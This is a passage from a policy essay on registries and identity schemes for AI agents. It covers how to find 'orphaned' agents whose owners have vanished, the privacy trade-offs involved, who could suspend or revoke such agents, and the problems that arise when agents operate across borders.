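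*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) sets out a technical design in which the responsible person or company publishes a signed record for each agent in the domain name system. The record points to the agent's keys, current status and history log. DNSid is a hybrid, since each person or company holds its own records and the log may be public or private. DNSid has no directory, so nobody could list all its agents by browsing.

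The companies behind these proposals have an interest in the outcome. Identity Digital (2026) says it has the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains (endings such as .com). Domain Name Wire (2026) notes that other domain companies, including GoDaddy, are promoting the same approach. GoDaddy also employs the ledger proposal's first author. If every agent needed a domain name, both companies could sell many more. But Ihsanullah lets a company put all its agents under one domain it already owns, so the extra sales might be modest. Drake has a similar interest, since he runs a registrar in his own scheme.

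### Three kinds of query

Most designers expected a counterparty to check an agent during a transaction. The check takes a moment, involves no people and establishes only that the ID is genuine and still valid. Under DNSid, a service must fetch the agent's current status before each new interaction and must not treat the agent as active if the status is missing or out of date. Courtney and colleagues let each client choose among three levels of verification. Only the most thorough level consults the log, and a client that can't reach the log falls back to a weaker check and records that it did so.

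These checks don't look for orphans, but the suspension of an orphan's ID takes effect only through them.

After a complaint, someone looks up one agent to find out who is accountable for it. Speed matters less, and the person asking may have to show a reason. In Ihsanullah's main example, an agent signs a financial report and shuts down, and months later an auditor needs to know who was responsible at the time. The auditor could find this in a DNSid log even if the domain had since changed hands. The log would be just as useful for an agent that is still running after its principal has gone.

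A bulk search for principals who do not respond covers the whole list, without a complaint or suspect to start from. The searcher needs every record, a way to contact each principal and some evidence of which agents are running. Unless a public event such as a dissolution exposes an orphaned agent that nobody complains about, only a bulk search can find it, yet the proposals neglect this kind of search.

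### Whether anyone has to run a bulk search

None of these schemes requires anyone to search for silent principals. Chan and colleagues have the deployer investigate an agent after services report it. Drake's list of a registry operator's duties includes maintaining the database, preventing duplicate identities and serving the public, but not checking on anyone. In DNSid, the principal is supposed to update the agent's status, which an absent principal won't do.

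Courtney and colleagues come closest with a monitoring service that compares an agent's live records with those in the log and publishes any mismatch. It would miss the bookkeeping agent, though, because that agent's live records would still match the log after the firm dissolved.

Companies that follow *Control 3.6*, the framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, search all their own records every quarter. But they don't search anyone else's, and adopting the framework doesn't give them a duty to the public. According to Biometric Update, technical standards can define how to identify an agent, but not who must comply or what happens if they don't. Governments have to decide that. Existing consumer protection or business records law might already oblige a registrar to investigate silent customers, but none of the proposals relies on such a law.

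Following up flagged agents is affordable if the registry is in good order. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 agents, one contact test flagged 5,750, including 800 real orphans. If each follow-up takes half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour, the total is $115,000, or $144 per orphan and $1.15 per registered agent. In the version where half of the other entries were dead, the test flagged 42,875 agents, and following them up would cost about $857,000, or more than $1,000 per orphan. Clearing out dead entries first would save most of that money.

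A small registration fee could therefore pay for the search, but those who might run it have little reason to. A hosting company gains nothing by discovering that a customer who prepaid for three years has disappeared. A registrar that reports many missing principals may look careless next to a competitor that never checks. The people who would benefit, such as clients paying invoices for a service that has stopped, don't know they have a problem.

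If the ledger were public, outsiders could search it without waiting for anyone to be required to. Courtney and colleagues expect companies to go through whole logs and publish trust scores for agents, and a score could include how long ago a human last did anything. The version number would be one clue, because any change to an agent's software requires a new registration. If an agent's certificate has been renewed for three years and its version has never changed, it may have no one maintaining it, or it may be a simple program that works. The scoring company would have to contact the principal to find out, and the log might contain only a domain name.

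### The privacy objection

A bulk search is easiest when one organization holds everybody's contact details, and that is also what worries privacy advocates most. Chan and colleagues, who propose IDs, set out many of the risks themselves. Flanagan raised related concerns in December 2026. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Services can recognize an agent that uses the same ID everywhere, and can combine what they know about it.
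2. What they know about the agent reveals a lot about its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline website would normally learn much less. Chan and colleagues add that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the ID contains no name.
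3. Anyone who can recognize a particular agent can try to influence it or its user. Advertisers might try to get it to buy their products, political campaigns might use it to sway its user's vote, and governments might impose rules on particular agents.
4. If a database connects IDs to names, people will try to get the names. Hackers might steal it, and a government that oversteps its powers might force a deployer to hand it over.
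5. Users may not be able to refuse. If agents with IDs come to prefer dealing with each other, people whose agents don't have one will be at a disadvantage.

If all five are right, an ID system could expose a very large number of people in order to deal with a few badly behaved or abandoned agents.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for a personal assistant that runs for years, but they matter much less for an agent that sends a firm's invoices. The fifth depends on how widely services require IDs, which nobody knows yet. The fourth is the most relevant to orphans, because a service can check an agent's ID without knowing anyone's name, but a searcher needs some way to contact a principal to ask whether they are still there.

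According to Biometric Update, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Privacy advocates can cite this as evidence that governments do make demands that depend on who the users are, and argue that better records would make such demands easier to carry out. Supporters of IDs can reply that the lack of records didn't protect anybody, since all users lost access.

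### Replies, and what happened to domain names

The usual reply is selective disclosure, which means showing each party only what it needs. Flanagan observes that a service can confirm an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. Chan and colleagues would give the results of identity checks only to government authorities, but they admit that it may be hard to stop a recipient from passing a name on. Limiting access to authorities also doesn't stop the authorities themselves from misusing the names.

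In Ihsanullah's version, the agent's domain name serves as a pseudonym for the person behind it. Casual observers see only that name, and identifying the person when necessary may require help from a registrar or a court. He presents this as a deliberate privacy feature.

Domain name records have already gone from public to restricted. Until 2018, anyone could look up the name, address and telephone number of most domain owners. When the GDPR took effect that May, ICANN allowed registrars to hide personal details from the public. Many hid companies' details as well, since they didn't have to distinguish companies from individuals. Anyone who wants a hidden owner's name now has to ask the registrar, give a reason and wait for a decision.

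Selective disclosure therefore still allowed lookups after a complaint, but made them slower and less certain. It ended bulk searches by outsiders, so a university couldn't get the addresses it would need to repeat ICANN's accuracy test today. DNSid would have the same problem, because it relies on domain registration to lead to a real person. A registry of agents that included personal contact details would probably have to withhold those details from the public from the start, at least in Europe.

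Record holders could help find orphaned agents without disclosing anyone's name. A registrar could write to its customers using the contact details it already has, record who answered, and release only the result, such as "no reply since March". Services could use that result without learning who the customer was.

A published list of agents whose owners don't answer would be very useful to thieves, because an unattended agent with a working bank login is a better target than one whose owner reads the statements. It would be safer for the registrar to tell the hosting company about an agent first, and to publish only after somebody had secured it.

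### Who could stop the agent

Once a search has confirmed that an agent is orphaned, several organizations might be able to act. The suggested order below puts those that can stop the agent quickly and reversibly ahead of those with more legal power.

| Contact | What it can do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, if there is one | Pause or stop the agent itself | It may not respond, and many agents have no deployer |
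| Hosting company or AI company | Switch off the server, or stop answering the agent's requests | A contract with the missing customer, and no duty to strangers |
| Registrar | Suspend the agent's ID, if the scheme allows it | Services that don't check IDs are unaffected |
| Regulator | Order any of the above to act | It needs a legal power that covers the case |
| Court | Order any of the above to act, or seize the agent's money | Slow and expensive, and somebody has to bring the case |

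The registrar can do less than the hosting company because it can only withdraw the agent's credentials, but it can still provide important evidence. If the invoiced client asks the hosting company to switch off another customer's server, the company will probably refuse, and rightly, because she might be a competitor with a grudge. A dated finding from the registrar that the firm dissolved in April and that nobody has taken over the agent gives the company a much better reason to act.

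Pausing the agent is safer than deleting it. The hosting company could block outgoing email and keep the server's contents for six months, in case one of the partners or a creditor needs the records. Going to court should rarely be necessary for an agent that sends invoices, but is more likely for an agent that holds money, because people will disagree about who gets it.

### When the owner is only slow

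Some people don't answer the registrar because they are in hospital or on a long trip, or because they never read that mailbox. Suspending their agents can do damage. Suppose a woman's agent reorders her elderly father's medication every month, and she spends six weeks in intensive care. The registrar writes to her twice and gets no answer. If it suspends the agent, the pharmacy may reject the next order while she can't place it herself.

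A simple rule is to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a mistake. Let H be the harm that the agent would do in the next month if it were an orphan, and C the harm that a month's suspension would do to an attentive owner. If p is the probability that the agent is an orphan, suspending it is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

For the bookkeeping agent, suppose H is $300 in invoices that clients shouldn't pay and C is $100 for the nuisance of sending invoices by hand, so the threshold is 25%. In the earlier example, one failed contact test gave a probability of 14%, so the registrar should keep looking. Two independent failures gave 72%, which is enough. For the medication agent, suppose H is $50 and C is $5,000. The threshold is 99%, so the registrar should leave the agent alone unless it is almost certain that the agent is orphaned.

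A registrar usually won't know what an agent does, so it can't estimate either number very well. At enrolment, it could ask principals whether interrupting the agent would be dangerous and, if so, ask for the name of a second person to contact. Everyone would be tempted to say yes, but having to name somebody might discourage false answers.

Instead of suspending an agent whose principal is silent, a service could slow it down, as Chan and colleagues suggest for agents without IDs. An agent that places one medication order a month could still do so, while one that sends thousands of messages would slow down a lot.

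### Schemes that allow revocation and schemes that forbid it

The proposals disagree about who may end an agent's identity, and the disagreement matters most when the principal is gone.

| Scheme | Who can end the identity | Who is left to do it for an orphan |
|---|---|---|
| China's identity codes | A registrar | The registrar |
| Agent Name Service v2 | The platform that hosts the agent, by a signed request | The platform, unless the missing principal ran it |
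| DNSid | The accountable person or company | Nobody |
| Agent Identity Registry System | Whoever has one of the agent's keys | The agent itself, or someone who gets into its server |

The original *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) gave the registration authority a more active role. The authority would have validated the legal entity behind an agent and handled revocation, so it would have known whose ID it was withdrawing.

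Ihsanullah's DNSid comes close to solving the problem. It requires the principal's signing key to be different from the agent's, and only the principal's key can revoke the identity. An agent with only its own key therefore can't confirm its own status. One of the permitted reasons for revocation is "cessationOfOperation", which fits the bookkeeping firm, but the firm no longer exists and so can't sign the revocation.

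DNSid has a slow remedy, since the principal also has to keep the status service online. When the firm's domain or web hosting lapses, services can no longer get a current status and have to stop treating the agent as active, without any authority having to decide it. The delay depends on how far ahead the partners paid, which was usually three years.

Drake argues for forbidding revocation because a power to end identities will attract abuse. He acknowledges that forbidding it in the protocol doesn't put anyone beyond the reach of a court. A court could still order the authority to withdraw a registrar's accreditation. Because the system has no way to single out one agent, that would cut off every agent at the registrar until each one moved elsewhere. Drake might say this is useful because a government will hesitate to disrupt thousands of agents to reach one, but the 18-day shutdown of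 Anthropic's models suggests that governments and companies don't always hesitate.

For orphans, the best compromise is probably a temporary suspension that lapses unless somebody renews it. It would give an abusive government less power than permanent revocation would, and an owner who responds late could undo it. In China's scheme, a registrar can suspend and reactivate an agent's identity. DNSid has no equivalent, and a revoked identity can never become active again. A replacement starts with no history, so an attentive owner whose agent's identity was revoked by mistake would lose years of reputation.

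A registry that refuses even temporary suspension could still mark an entry "principal not found". Similarly, Drake allows findings that a registrar fabricated evidence to appear as notes on the records that registrar handled. For a missing principal, the registry would have to get the information from the registrar.

### Agents that cross borders

The bookkeeping partners might live in Canada, rent a server in Germany and use a model from an American company. A Canadian official could confirm that the firm had dissolved. But a Canadian order wouldn't normally bind the German hosting company, which might also worry that giving a foreign official its customer's address would break European privacy law.

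Drake's single worldwide registry would at least let officials in all three countries use the same identifier. It wouldn't make them trust the same registrars, and Drake expects some services to prefer one that answers to their own country's courts. A registrar that a German court can easily reach may be hard for a Canadian court to reach.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is working on some of the technical side. According to Biometric Update, its security group had 25 work items on AI agents by late 2026, up from eight a year earlier, including work on the ability to suspend agents. A separate ITU group on trust and identity has the backing of 54 governments. A common format for suspension notices would let the German hosting company check that a notice came from the Canadian authorities. German law would still determine whether the company had to comply, so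 for now the quickest route may be to send it proof of the dissolution and ask it to apply its own terms of service.
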